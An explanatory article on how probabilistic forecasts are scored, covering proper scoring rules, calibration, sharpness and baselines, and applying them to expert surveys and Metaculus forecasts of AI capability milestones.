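# How well forecasts of AI capabilities and behavior have scored on calibration and sharpness

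## How a forecast is scored

A forecast about artificial intelligence (AI) is a prediction of what AI systems will be able to do or how they will behave. Companies that train AI models often forecast from scaling laws, which are curves that relate a model's performance to the computing power and data used to train it. Companies and outside testers also run evaluations, which are structured tests, and use the results to predict what a model will do after its public release. Other forecasts come from the judgment of researchers who answer surveys and of people with good forecasting records who compete in tournaments. Developers and governments use all of these forecasts when they decide whether to release a system and what precautions to demand. A claim that a system is safe is also a forecast, because it amounts to giving some harm a low probability.

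A probabilistic forecast gives a probability for an event, or a spread of probabilities over the values of a quantity, before the outcome is known. The question resolves when the outcome settles it under rules set in advance. Nobody can grade the prediction that AI will soon transform medicine, because no outcome would settle it. A single probabilistic forecast is also hard to grade, because a 70% chance of rain is compatible with both a wet day and a dry one. Grading therefore requires a record of many forecasts and their outcomes. Most grading methods come from meteorology, where outcomes are usually known within a few days.

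In 1884 J. P. Finley published the results of an experiment in forecasting tornadoes in the central and eastern United States, and reported that more than 95% of his forecasts had been correct. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) calls this episode "a signal event" in the history of checking forecasts. Tornadoes are so rare that a person who forecast "no tornado" for every district on every day would also have been right nearly every time, so Finley's percentage could not show that he knew anything about tornadoes.

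### Calibration, sharpness and discrimination

A forecaster is calibrated if about 70% of the events given a 70% probability happen, and likewise at every other level. Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau published an early check of calibration in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), which sorted 85 forecasts of rain by the probability stated. It rained 7% of the time when the forecast was below 20%, but only half the time when it was 80% or more. Brier advised the forecaster to adjust the scale.

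In the same figures, rain became steadily more frequent as the stated probability rose, from 7% in the lowest group through 10%, 29% and 40% to 50% in the highest, so the forecasts did separate wetter occasions from drier ones. This ability is called discrimination. (Meteorologists usually call it "resolution", which can be confused with the resolving of a question.) One common measure of it, the AUC or "area under the curve", is the chance that a randomly chosen event received a higher probability than a randomly chosen non-event. A value of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023) point out in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* that the AUC ignores calibration entirely. Halving every probability, for example, would not change it.

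Sharpness is how concentrated the forecasts are, regardless of the outcomes. Probabilities near 0 or 1 are sharp, and so are narrow intervals. Anyone can be sharp by always saying 99%, and a forecaster who knows the long-run frequency of an event can be calibrated by quoting it every time. Doing both is harder. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) defines the goal of forecasting as maximizing sharpness subject to calibration.

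They support the principle with a simulation. A computer draws a number μ from a bell curve centered on zero, then draws the outcome from a second bell curve centered on μ, and repeats this 10,000 times. An ideal forecaster sees μ each time and gives the correct curve. A "climatological" forecaster never sees μ and always gives the same broad curve, which describes the outcomes correctly in the long run. Both give 90% intervals, ranges that should contain the outcome nine times in ten. The ideal forecaster's intervals contained it 90.0% of the time and the climatological forecaster's 90.7%, so calibration alone does not distinguish the two. But the ideal forecaster's intervals were narrower, with an average width of 3.29 compared with 4.65.

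Another forecaster in the simulation takes the correct curve and, at random, shifts it half a unit up, shifts it half a unit down, or makes it too wide. Every forecast is wrong, yet the 90% intervals contained the outcome 89.5% of the time because the errors cancelled. Good overall coverage can therefore hide faults that would show up if the forecasts were split into groups. Gneiting and colleagues conjectured, but did not prove, that the sharpest sufficiently calibrated forecaster is the ideal one. They also constructed cases in which a forecaster who passes a weaker test of calibration is sharper than the ideal.

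### Proper scoring rules

Calibration and sharpness are separate quantities, and anyone who has to rank forecasters will want a single number. Brier's worry was that a badly chosen number corrupts the forecasts. Forecasters who know how they will be graded may end up "playing the system" and stating something other than what they believe. He proposed a rule that leaves no room for this. Write p for the stated probability, and y for the outcome, with y = 1 if the event happens and y = 0 if it does not. Then, for one question,

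Brier score = (p − y)²

and the score for a record is the average over its questions. Lower is better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. Brier's own formula adds up the squared errors for "rain" and for "no rain", so his figures are twice the modern ones. The ten rain forecasts he worked through as an illustration scored 0.19, which today would be 0.095.

The main alternative goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who lectured to the Royal Statistical Society in September 1951 on a method for encouraging people to give accurate probabilities, a lecture reprinted as Good (1992), *Rational Decisions*. It takes the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened:

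log score = −ln p if the event happens, −ln(1 − p) if it does not

Lower is also better on the logarithmic score. Always forecasting 50% scores 0.69. A 99% forecast scores 0.01 if the event happens and 4.6 if it does not, and a 100% forecast scores infinity if the event does not happen.

Both are proper scoring rules, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they believe. For the Brier score the proof takes three lines. Suppose a forecaster believes that the event has probability q and states p. With probability q the penalty will be (1 − p)², and with probability 1 − q it will be p², so

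expected Brier score = q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²
= p² − 2pq + q
= (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

If a forecaster believes an event has probability q but reports p, the expected Brier score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The choice of p affects only the first term, which is zero when p = q and positive otherwise. Reporting q is therefore the only way to get the lowest expected score, so the Brier score is "strictly" proper. The log score is also strictly proper, because its expected penalty, −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p), has its only minimum at p = q.

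Using the distance between forecast and outcome, |p − y|, as the penalty rewards overstated confidence, although many people think it looks fairer than its square. If a forecaster believes the probability is q and states p, the expected penalty is q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p, or q + p(1 − 2q), which is a straight line in p. When q is above 50%, the line slopes downward, so the forecaster minimizes the expected penalty by stating 100%. Someone who believes 70% expects a penalty of 0.42 if they say so and 0.30 if they state 100%.

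Tuning forecasts to an improper score can make them more overconfident, as Gneiting and Raftery (2005) showed with real data in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*. They took 16,015 forecasts of air pressure over the Pacific Northwest whose spreads were too narrow, with actual errors about 1.55 times as large as the spreads implied. They then calculated what factor to multiply the spreads by to get the best average score. Four proper rules gave factors between 1.62 and 2.41. The improper "linear" score is the height of the forecast curve at the value that occurred, and is the counterpart of plain distance for forecasts of quantities. It gave a factor of 0.05, which would shrink intervals that were already too narrow to a twentieth of their width.

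Plain accuracy, the share of forecasts on the right side of 50%, has a milder fault. It doesn't penalize forecasters for reporting their true probabilities, but it doesn't reward them for it either, because it scores 51% and 99% the same. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) accept accuracy as a sanity check but reject it as a main measure.

There are infinitely many proper rules, and a theorem of Leonard Savage from 1971, with a forerunner by McCarthy in 1956, describes all of them for yes-or-no questions. Take any convex (bowl-shaped) function φ on the interval from 0 to 1. Draw the tangent to its curve at the stated probability p. The penalty is the gap between the curve and the tangent at the outcome:

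S(p, y) = φ(y) − φ(p) − φ′(p)(y − p)

This is the Brier score when φ(t) = t² and the log score when φ(t) = t ln t + (1 − t) ln(1 − t). The rule is proper because the tangent never rises above the curve, and it meets the curve at the believed probability q only if the forecaster drew the tangent there. Gneiting and Raftery extended the result to forecasts of almost any kind of outcome. Meteorologists, economists and psychologists had already been working with such rules since the 1970s, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025).

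### Ten tests, three forecasters

Suppose three people forecast an AI model's chance of passing each of ten tests, and the model then passes five. Forecaster A said 50% for every test. Forecaster B said 80% for five tests, of which the model passed four, and 20% for the other five, of which it passed one. Forecaster C grouped the tests as B did but said 95% and 5%.

B was surprised twice, by a failure after forecasting an 80% chance of a pass and by a pass after forecasting 20%. Each of those two forecasts scores 0.8² = 0.64 and each of the other eight scores 0.2² = 0.04, for an average of 0.16. The same two results surprised C, whose forecasts score 0.9025 on each of them and 0.0025 on each of the other eight, for an average of 0.1825.

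| Forecaster | Stated probabilities | Brier score | Log score | Calibration error | Discrimination | Base-rate uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% on all ten | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| B | 80% and 20% | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| C | 95% and 5% | 0.1825 | 0.64 | 0.0225 | 0.09 | 0.25 |

The last three columns follow a decomposition that the meteorologist Allan Murphy published in 1973. Group the forecasts by stated probability. Let group k contain nₖ of the N forecasts, all with probability pₖ, let fₖ be the frequency with which events in that group happened, and let f be the frequency over the whole record. Then

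Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + base-rate uncertainty

calibration error = Σ (nₖ/N)(pₖ − fₖ)²
discrimination = Σ (nₖ/N)(fₖ − f)²
base-rate uncertainty = f(1 − f)

C's calibration error is (0.95 − 0.80)² = 0.0225 in both groups. B and C sorted the tests identically, so they have the same discrimination, (0.80 − 0.50)² = 0.09, and the same AUC, 0.80. A is perfectly calibrated, but its AUC is 0.50, so its forecasts don't help predict which tests the model will pass.

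In *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, Siegert derives the decomposition with almost no algebra by comparing three scores. The first is the score of the original forecasts, the second is their score after each stated probability is replaced with the frequency observed at that level, and the third is the score of a constant forecast of the overall frequency. For C these are 0.1825, 0.16 and 0.25. Calibration error is how much correcting the probabilities would lower C's score, 0.1825 − 0.16. Discrimination is how much lower the corrected forecasts score than the constant one, 0.25 − 0.16. The method works for the log score or any other score. It also shows that C's knowledge is as good as B's, since a reader who knew how much C exaggerates could change every 95% to 80% and have B's forecasts.

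Poorly calibrated forecasts and poorly discriminating ones can get nearly the same Brier score. Dimitriadis and colleagues compared four institutions' day-ahead solar flare forecasts for 2016 and 2017. The Korean Space Weather Agency had a Brier score of 0.184 and Trinity College Dublin 0.193. The Korean forecasts were well calibrated, with an error of 0.007, but discriminated poorly (0.035). The Dublin forecasts discriminated better (0.052) but were much worse calibrated (0.034). Rescaling the probabilities could fix most of the Dublin forecasts' weakness but would not help the Korean ones.

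The order of these two reverses on the log score. Dublin scored 0.587 and the Korean agency scored infinity, because at least once the agency gave a probability of 0 to something that happened or 1 to something that didn't. Neither score is wrong. Dimitriadis and colleagues explain the disagreement by considering users who take precautions whenever the forecast probability exceeds some threshold θ, which is low if a missed event is much worse than a false alarm and high in the opposite case. Every proper score is a weighted average of such users' losses. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, while the log score weights them in proportion to 1/(θ(1 − θ)), which grows without limit as θ approaches 0 or 1. This is also why the two scores treat very rare events so differently. The economist Reinhard Selten thought it unacceptable that one wrong zero should be "an unforgivable sin",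 and for solar flares he may well have been right. A severe penalty seems easier to defend if the event is a catastrophe, because a forecaster who called it impossible has misled the users with the lowest thresholds.

Murphy's calculations need groups of forecasts that share the same probability, but most real records contain many different probabilities. The usual remedy is to put forecasts into bins, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, but the choice of bins then affects the result. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) warns that small changes in the bins can drastically alter a calibration plot, though less so with more data. Siegert notes that when nearly every forecast has its own value, the observed frequencies become meaningless, because a group with one forecast can only have a frequency of 0 or 1. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (2020)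 describes a method in which an algorithm chooses the bins, under the sole condition that observed frequency must not fall as stated probability rises. This removes the temptation to try several sets of bins and report the most favorable result.

### Forecasts of a quantity

Many questions about AI ask how much or when, such as what score a model will reach on a benchmark (a standard set of test problems) by the end of a year. A full forecast of that kind is a curve F, where F(z) is the stated probability that the quantity will be z or less. The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, treats the curve as a bundle of yes-or-no forecasts, one for each possible threshold z, and adds up their Brier scores:

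CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1{z ≥ y})² dz

Here y is the value that occurred, and 1{z ≥ y} equals 1 for thresholds z at or above y and 0 for thresholds below it. The CRPS is proper and has the same units as the quantity being forecast. If the forecast is a single number, the CRPS reduces to the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, so it can compare forecasts that give a distribution with forecasts that give only one number.

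For example, two forecasts of a benchmark score might both be bell curves centered on 60 points, with standard deviations of 5 and 10. If the result is 60, the sharper forecast has a CRPS of 1.2 and the broader one 2.3. If the result is 80, the sharper one scores 17.2 and the broader one 14.5. A single-number forecast of 60 would score 0 if the result is 60 and 20 if it is 80. The log score can also be used for quantities, as minus the logarithm of the height of the forecast curve at the outcome. It depends only on that height, whereas the CRPS also gives credit for probability placed near the outcome.

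Often a forecaster offers only an interval. For an interval from l to u that ought to contain the outcome with probability 1 − α, Gneiting and Raftery recommend the interval score:

interval score = (u − l) + (2/α)(l − y) if y < l, or + (2/α)(y − u) if y > u

An interval forecast's score is its width plus a penalty proportional to how far the result falls outside it, so lower scores are better. The penalty is 2/α per point, which is 20 for a 90% interval (α = 0.1). Suppose one person forecasts 40 to 80 and another forecasts 50 to 70. If the result is 65, they score 40 and 20. If it is 85, the wide interval scores 40 + 20 × 5 = 140 and the narrow one scores 20 + 20 × 15 = 320.

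Choosing the narrowest intervals among those that contain the outcome as often as stated can favor a worse forecast. Gneiting and Raftery showed this on a simulated series whose uncertainty rises and falls over time, with 100,000 intervals from each of three methods. All three methods contained the outcome almost exactly 95% of the time. The method with the narrowest intervals, 3.79 wide on average, gave false precision when uncertainty was highest by shrinking them to a point, and made up for the misses with wider intervals in calmer periods. Intervals from the true distribution were slightly wider, at 4.00 on average, but had a better interval score, 9.55 compared with 10.64.

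One can see what kind of mistake a forecaster tends to make by recording the percentile of the forecast distribution at which each outcome falls. For a calibrated forecaster, these percentiles spread evenly from 0 to 100. According to Gneiting and colleagues, clusters at both ends usually mean that the forecasts were too narrow, a cluster in the middle usually means that they were too wide, and a slope toward one side usually means that they were biased. A forecaster who habitually underestimates AI progress would see most outcomes fall at high percentiles.

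### Baselines and skill

A Brier score is hard to interpret without knowing how often the event happens. If an event happens with frequency b and a forecaster says b every time, the expected Brier score is b(1 − b). That is 0.25 for events that happen half the time and 0.0475 for events that happen one time in twenty. A score of 0.05 would be excellent on the first kind of question, but on the second it is slightly worse than a forecaster would be expected to get by always giving the base rate.

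Mixing questions with different base rates can also distort rankings. Paleka and colleagues imagine 50 questions with a base rate of 50% and 50 with a base rate of 5%. A forecaster who predicts the rarer events perfectly but knows only the base rate for the other questions gets an average Brier score of about 0.125. Another forecaster, who knows only the base rate for the rarer events and is moderately good on the other questions, averages about 0.10 and ranks higher, because lower scores are better.

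The remedy is a baseline, a simple rule that a forecast ought to beat. Skill is the share by which the forecast improves on the baseline's score. For the scores in which perfection is zero,

skill = 1 − (forecast's score / baseline's score)

A perfect forecast has a skill of 100% and the baseline has a skill of 0%. Negative skill means the forecast did worse than the baseline. With A as the baseline, B's skill is 36% on the Brier score and 28% on the log score, while C's is 27% and 8%. On the log score, overconfidence cancelled most of the benefit C got from sorting the tests correctly.

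How good a forecast looks depends heavily on the baseline it is compared with. The traditional baseline is the overall frequency of the event, which has a small unfair advantage because nobody knows that frequency until the record is complete. In Brier's ten rain forecasts, it rained three times. Always saying 30% would have scored 0.42 on his doubled scale, while a forecaster using an older average of 20%, for example, would have scored a slightly worse 0.44.

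A greater problem arises when the quantity has a trend. Siegert examined forecasts of average summer temperature in Europe from 1983 to 2009, a period of warming. The forecasts had a CRPS of 0.138 degrees. A baseline that used the spread of temperatures over the whole period scored 0.22, so the forecasts' skill was about 37%. Against a baseline that started from the previous summer's temperature, which scored 0.18, their skill was only about 23%. Measures of AI capability have mostly climbed, often steeply, so a baseline that continues the recent trend is harder to beat than one that assumes no change from the last value. A forecaster who beats the no-change baseline may have recognized only that the measure is rising.

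A simple baseline that includes its own estimate of uncertainty can be well calibrated, so a competing method has to improve on its sharpness. For a wind farm on the border of Oregon and Washington, Gneiting and colleagues built a baseline that used the latest wind speed as the central forecast for two hours ahead and the method's 19 most recent errors as the spread. Its 90% intervals contained the outcome in 89.2% of 5,136 forecasts.

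Gneiting and Raftery note that dividing a proper score by a baseline's score to measure skill generally makes the result improper, so a forecaster trying to maximize skill may gain by reporting probabilities they don't believe. Murphy showed that, for the Brier score, this advantage shrinks as the number of independent forecasts grows. It may still matter in a contest with a dozen questions.

### Few questions, and questions that move together

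The conclusion that C's forecasts were overconfident rests on ten tests. If C's probabilities had been exactly right, each test would have had a 5% chance of a surprise, and two or more surprises in ten would still occur about 9% of the time. Exactly two surprises are only about four times as likely under B's probabilities as under C's. This is some evidence against C, but not enough for most people to act on. Twenty surprises in a hundred tests would be conclusive, because a forecaster who was right to say 95% would see at least that many in fewer than one in a million such records.

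A frequency f observed in n independent questions has a standard error, or typical chance deviation, of √(f(1 − f)/n). For events given an 80% chance, the standard error is 18 percentage points with five questions and 4 with a hundred. These counts apply to each level of probability separately, so a record of fifty questions spread evenly over ten levels has only five at each, which barely tests calibration. For this reason, Dimitriadis and colleagues draw a band on their calibration plots to show how far a perfectly calibrated forecaster's curve would stray by chance in 90% of cases. On a short record, the band is so wide that nearly any forecaster's curve fits inside it.

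Mistakes in resolving questions distort measured calibration most for forecasts near 0% or 100%. Paleka and colleagues cite an error rate of 1% to 5% in one set of automatically resolved questions. If 2% of answers are wrong, a perfectly calibrated forecaster who says 99% a hundred times should expect to appear wrong about three times instead of once, and will look overconfident.

All this arithmetic assumes that the questions are independent. If every pair of outcomes has a correlation of ρ, then n questions tell a grader about as much on calibration as

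n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With fifty questions and a correlation of 0.3, that is about three. Questions about AI are prone to this. Whether models pass a coding test, a mathematics test and a biology test by December depends in large part on how fast the whole field moves that year, and a forecaster who misjudges the pace will be wrong about all three together. A long list of resolved questions from a single year can amount to a handful of real observations.

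Paleka and colleagues give the example of a conclave in which 100 cardinals elect one of their number pope, with a separate forecasting question for each cardinal's chances. A forecaster who gives every cardinal 1% is perfectly calibrated, because one of the hundred is elected. Another forecaster gives 10% to each of five favorites and about 0.5% to everyone else, and one of the favorites wins. This second record looks poorly calibrated, since 20% of the 10% forecasts came true and none of the 0.5% ones did, but it was more useful. It also has the better Brier score, 0.0085 against 0.0099 (lower is better), which is one reason not to judge a record by calibration alone.

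Correlated questions also favor gamblers. In an extreme case, every answer in a contest depends on one toss-up election. Honest forecasters say 50% on every question and score 0.25 whoever wins. A gambler who treats one result as certain has an equal chance of scoring 0 or 1, which averages 0.5 and is much worse. But if at least one entrant gambles each way, a gambler is sure to come first. The Brier score is still proper because honesty still gives the best expected score, but a prize for first place doesn't reward expected score. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, who admitted to arranging his answers to raise his chance of winning at the expense of accuracy on each question. Overconfident forecasters can also win without intending to gamble. Among many forecasters with different fixed opinions, the leader after a single eventful year is likely to be someone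 who was overconfident about outcomes that happened to occur.

A single election or unexpected leap in technology can affect many questions about the same year, and adding more questions about that year does little to fix this. Paleka and colleagues recommend scoring forecasters over several separate periods, changing both the date of the forecasts and the dates the questions resolve, so that the same event doesn't affect more than one period.

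## The 2016 expert survey and the Metaculus questions on AI

In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, asked researchers who had published at either of two leading machine-learning conferences when AI would reach various milestones. About one in five replied, 352 in all. The main question was about human-level AI, and nobody can grade those answers yet. But the survey also covered 32 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry and winning at poker, and some of those forecasts could be checked by 2023.

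### Grading the 2016 milestones

For each task, the researchers estimated the number of years until there would be a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance that it was feasible. A task was "feasible" if one of the best-resourced labs could do it within a year if it chose to. A Brier score needs a probability for a fixed date, so Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, constructed probabilities from the median answers. He was writing 6.5 years after the survey, and "feasible" allowed a lab one more year to do the work, so he looked for the chance the researchers had given each task of being feasible within 5.5 years. He rounded down to the highest of the three probabilities whose median date fell within that period, or up to 10% if none did. For writing simple algorithms in Python, for example, the median answers were 10% at 3 years, 50% at 10 and 90%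 at 20, so he scored this as a 10% forecast.

Levermore judged that AI had achieved 10 of the 32 tasks, though he thought the true number could be anywhere from 7 to 15. By his estimate the experts had expected about 9. His published table gives these results:

| Probability scored | Tasks | Achieved | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24 | 6 | 25% |
| 50% | 7 | 3 | 43% |
| 90% | 1 | 1 | 100% |

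After corrections, the experts' Brier score is 0.21. That is better than the 0.25 for a constant forecast of 50%, but only about 1% better than the 0.215 for a constant forecast of 31%, the base rate of tasks achieved. Levermore concluded that the experts "did a fairly good job". Their advantage over the base rate depends on poker, the only task in the 90% row. On the other 31 tasks, the experts scored 0.219, worse than the 0.206 for the base rate.

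Levermore warned that rounding down was unfair to the experts, but it made little difference to the score. Drawing straight lines between the three dates for each task and reading off the probability at 5.5 years gives a score of 0.216.

The experts deserve some credit for nearly predicting how many tasks AI would achieve, because nobody in 2016 could have known that the base rate would be 31%. They were much less successful at predicting which tasks those would be. The four tasks that they gave at least an even chance but that AI had not achieved were StarCraft, Angry Birds, learning Atari games in 20 minutes and folding laundry. AI had achieved six tasks from the 10% row, including transcribing speech, writing Python and answering open-ended questions. Levermore noted that AI had moved faster than expected in text and coding and slower in games and robotics, and these errors cancelled out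 in the total.

The score also depends heavily on how a few tasks are graded. Levermore first published a score of 0.19, then regraded two tasks after readers disputed them. He decided that AI had not beaten the best StarCraft players, which didn't change the score because a 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way. He also decided that AI could explain its choice of moves in a computer game. This raised the penalty for that task from 0.01 to 0.81 and the average from 0.1875 to 0.2125, which reduced the experts' skill from 13% to 1%. Readers also disputed the grade for high-school essays, which Levermore left as not achieved. Counting them as achieved would raise the average to 0.24, worse than the base rate, and reduce the experts' skill to −5%.

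To test whether the experts were too optimistic or too pessimistic, Levermore rescaled all their dates. The score worsened to about 0.27 when every date was 1.5 times as far away, and to 0.29 when every date was 1.5 times closer. (The uncorrected version gave 0.27 and 0.26.) He took this as slight evidence for the experts' remaining dates over much earlier or later ones. Applying his stated rounding rule to his table gives better scores for the rescaled dates, 0.24 for the later ones and 0.25 for the earlier ones, so the evidence is even weaker. He also randomly shuffled the forecasts among the tasks once and got 0.31. The average over all possible shuffles is 0.27, which suggests that the experts had some idea of which tasks would come first, although much of this advantage again comes from poker.

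### The same questions in 2022

Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022 with the same wording and about 740 respondents, most of them new. Readers who commented on Levermore's grading pointed out that this second panel expected some milestones to be several years away when AI had arguably already reached them. The clearest case is poker. The program Pluribus beat leading professionals in 2019, yet the median answer in 2022 was that AI would be good enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander also judges that AI became able to sort unfamiliar objects into classes and write simple Python algorithms in 2021, while the panel expected both in 2025. The Python case is more debatable, because the question could be read as requiring a system that had not already seen such algorithms in its training data.

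An innocent explanation is that people assume any milestone on a list of future milestones must be harder than it sounds. Alexander tested this using ChatGPT, which came out about three months after the survey closed and, three judges ruled, met five more of the milestones. Those five had not been met when the researchers answered, so listing them as future milestones was not misleading, but the median answers were still between four and ten years.

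Alexander also counts nine milestones that came earlier than the 2022 panel expected and none that came later. That count is weaker evidence than it looks, because none of the panel's median dates was before 2024, so any milestone he could grade in 2023 had to be early. He also finds that eight of the nine arrived by dates to which the panel had given less than a 10% chance. This is stronger evidence against the panel's calibration, since a calibrated panel should see that happen with only about three tasks in 32, however long one waits.

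One panel got the total right, but a similar panel six years later missed by a lot. Alexander suspects that many respondents chose a number of years that sounded reasonable for a task of that difficulty, regardless of the current date. Between the surveys, their forecast dates would have stayed the same if they had been predicting a fixed date and had learned nothing new, and would have moved six years later if they had been repeating the same number of years. The median shift was three years. A panel with this habit will look accurate whenever progress happens to keep its usual pace, and Levermore's score may reflect this.

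The answers also depended on how Grace worded the question. The researchers surveyed in 2016 gave a median of 10 years for when AI would have an even chance of writing a top-forty song, but when asked for the probability that it could do so within 10 years, they gave 27.5%. For human-level AI, two wordings meant to be equivalent produced medians of 2061 and 2138. Levermore found that, across ten tasks, asking for a probability led to later forecasts on five, earlier ones on two and the same on three. A grader using the other wording would therefore have scored different probabilities from the same people.

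### Metaculus and the meaning of chance

Metaculus is a public forecasting site where thousands of people give probabilities on questions with written resolution rules, so a grader doesn't have to construct the forecasts afterwards. Its Community Prediction is the median of these forecasts, with more weight on recent ones. Its Metaculus Prediction combines them with more weight on people with good records, then moves the result toward 0% or 100% to correct for a crowd's average being too close to 50%.

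In March 2023, an analysis posted on a public forum found that the Community Prediction had a Brier score of 0.237 on questions in Metaculus's "artificial intelligence" category, compared with 0.126 on all questions, and concluded that the AI forecasts were close to random. Metaculus replied that this category held only some of its AI questions. Its staff gathered all 64 resolved yes-or-no questions from four AI categories and added 88 questions about quantities. They scored the quantity questions with the CRPS after rescaling each question's range to 0–1.

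| Questions | Community Prediction | Metaculus Prediction | Baseline chosen by Metaculus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 yes-or-no (Brier) | 0.207 | 0.182 | 0.25 |
| 88 quantities (CRPS) | 0.096 | 0.103 | 0.172 |

The staff also simulated random outcomes on the assumption that the Community Prediction was perfectly calibrated. Its score was worse than 0.207 in nearly a quarter of the simulations. The staff argued that because the data could not rule out perfect calibration, nobody could conclude that the forecasts were near chance. This doesn't follow, because someone who always forecasts the base rate is also perfectly calibrated.

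Both sides took 0.25 as the score of an ignorant forecaster, but that is the right figure only if half the questions resolve "Yes". On Metaculus far fewer do. In a later post about a tournament for forecasting bots, Metaculus put the share of "No" resolutions in its main feed at 70%. Its 2023 reply does not give the share for the 64 AI questions, but in the narrower category behind the 0.237 figure, 36.5% of the yes-or-no questions resolved "Yes". The skill of the two predictions on the 64 questions depends on which rate applied:

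| Share resolving "Yes" | Score of the constant forecast | Skill of Community Prediction | Skill of Metaculus Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 17% | 27% |
| 36.5% | 0.232 | 11% | 21% |
| 30% | 0.21 | 1% | 13% |

If fewer than about 29% of the 64 questions resolved "Yes", the Community Prediction scored worse than a constant forecast of the base rate would have. In the narrower category it scored slightly worse, 0.237 against 0.232. It also scored worse in an earlier check, from July 2021, of 41 yes-or-no questions on whether some AI development would happen by a given date. Eleven of these resolved "Yes", so a constant forecast of 27% would have scored 0.196. The Community Prediction, taken a quarter of the way through each question's life, scored 0.203. The crowd had expected about 17 of the 41 developments to happen, so it was overestimating progress at that time.

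The objection to all these baselines is that they use a frequency nobody knew in advance. Grilo (2023), in *Metaculus’ predictions are much better than low-information priors*, built one that a forecaster could have used. For each new question he took the earlier questions that shared a category with it and had already resolved, and forecast

(1 + number resolved "Yes") / (2 + number resolved)

This is Laplace's rule of succession, which starts at 50% and moves toward the observed frequency as results come in. It scored 0.248 on AI questions, hardly better than always saying 50%. Against it the Community Prediction, at 0.210 in Grilo's figures, has a skill of about 15%. The Metaculus Prediction, which he puts at 0.160 where Metaculus had reported 0.182, has a skill of about 35%. (The rule's score covers 56 of the 64 questions, so the comparison is approximate.)

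"Near chance" was therefore inaccurate for the Metaculus Prediction, which beats all of these baselines, and a slight exaggeration for the Community Prediction. Over all topics the Community Prediction scored 0.127 to the rule's 0.247, a skill of nearly 50%, so its forecasts were much less informative about AI than about other topics. Metaculus suggested that AI questions are harder, which is plausible. These scores are also averages over each question's whole life, including the last weeks, when the answer may be nearly obvious. A tenth of the way through a question's life, the Community Prediction scored 0.226 on AI questions.

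On questions about quantities, the Community Prediction's skill was 44%, measured against an easy baseline. The baseline spreads its probability evenly over the whole range that the question's author allowed, so if that range is wide, anyone with a rough idea of the answer will beat it. The lower number in the table doesn't support Metaculus's claim that the crowd forecast quantities better than events, because most of the thresholds in the CRPS are easy to forecast and even the uniform baseline scores 0.172. A forecast that continued the recent trend would have been a harder baseline to beat. The Metaculus Prediction did slightly worse than the plain median on these questions. A Metaculus staff member explained that the crowd had been overconfident on the questions it got most wrong, and that pushing its forecasts further toward the extremes made this worse.

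### The Open Philanthropy tournament

In 2019, the foundation Open Philanthropy paid Metaculus for a set of 111 questions on AI progress, with prize money and horizons from six months to more than six years. By June 2023, 69 had resolved unambiguously, and *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) scored the Metaculus Prediction as it stood when each question closed.

Prieto recorded where each outcome fell in the forecast distribution. Over all 69 questions the outcomes were spread evenly enough to be consistent with no bias, but the categories differed:

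| Category | Typical question | The forecasts' error |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | Best score on a standard test | Progress underestimated |
| Computing power | Total capacity of the top 500 supercomputers | Progress overestimated |
| Publications | Number of new papers in a subfield | Progress overestimated |
| Economic indicators | Market value of technology companies | Slightly overestimated, consistent with no bias |

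As with the 2016 survey, the total looked good partly because errors in opposite directions offset each other. The benchmark row is the most relevant to what AI systems can do, and there the forecasters were too cautious. Prieto doubts that some of the other questions measured AI progress. Many of the top supercomputers run scientific simulations, and some have no graphics chips, the kind mostly used to train AI. The number of papers posted in six months may depend mainly on conference deadlines.

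He measured accuracy with Metaculus's version of the log score, in which higher is better and a uniform forecast over the allowed range scores zero. The average was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all questions about quantities on the site. About 70% of the forecasts beat the uniform forecast. When the forecasters were too optimistic, they were usually far off, with the outcome more likely to fall below their 10th percentile than between the 10th and the 50th. If the forecasts were calibrated, four times as many outcomes would fall between the 10th and 50th percentiles as below the 10th.

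Scores were unrelated to the number of forecasters on a question or to the time between its closing and its resolution. But every question had between 25 and 100 forecasters, and Prieto thinks adding more people beyond 25 helps little. The comparison of times was mainly between waits of under a year and waits of about two years, because many of the longest questions were among the 42 that still had no usable answer. Most of the 69 questions that did have one resolved before the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 or very soon after.

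In a smaller tournament in late 2019 and early 2020, a mix of top Metaculus forecasters and AI safety experts averaged 1.77 on 11 questions about quantities. This could mean selected forecasters do better than an open crowd, but the questions were different and very few.

Forecasters outside Metaculus also underestimated progress on AI benchmarks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reviews an experiment that the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023, in which several groups forecast benchmark scores. Paid forecasters on another platform, Hypermind, underestimated progress by the widest margin. The Metaculus crowd and Steinhardt were the best calibrated. The review recommends holding regular tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away and keeping a running record of each group's accuracy.

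A more recent paper, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026), scores Metaculus forecasts on 568 yes-or-no questions, covering all topics, that resolved between 2019 and 2025. The Community Prediction had a Brier score of 0.084, about half the 0.161 scored by the best of the three AI models Spiro tested. He groups the questions under broad headings such as technology and economics and gives no separate score for AI, so we can't tell from his results whether the crowd has become better at forecasting AI since 2023.

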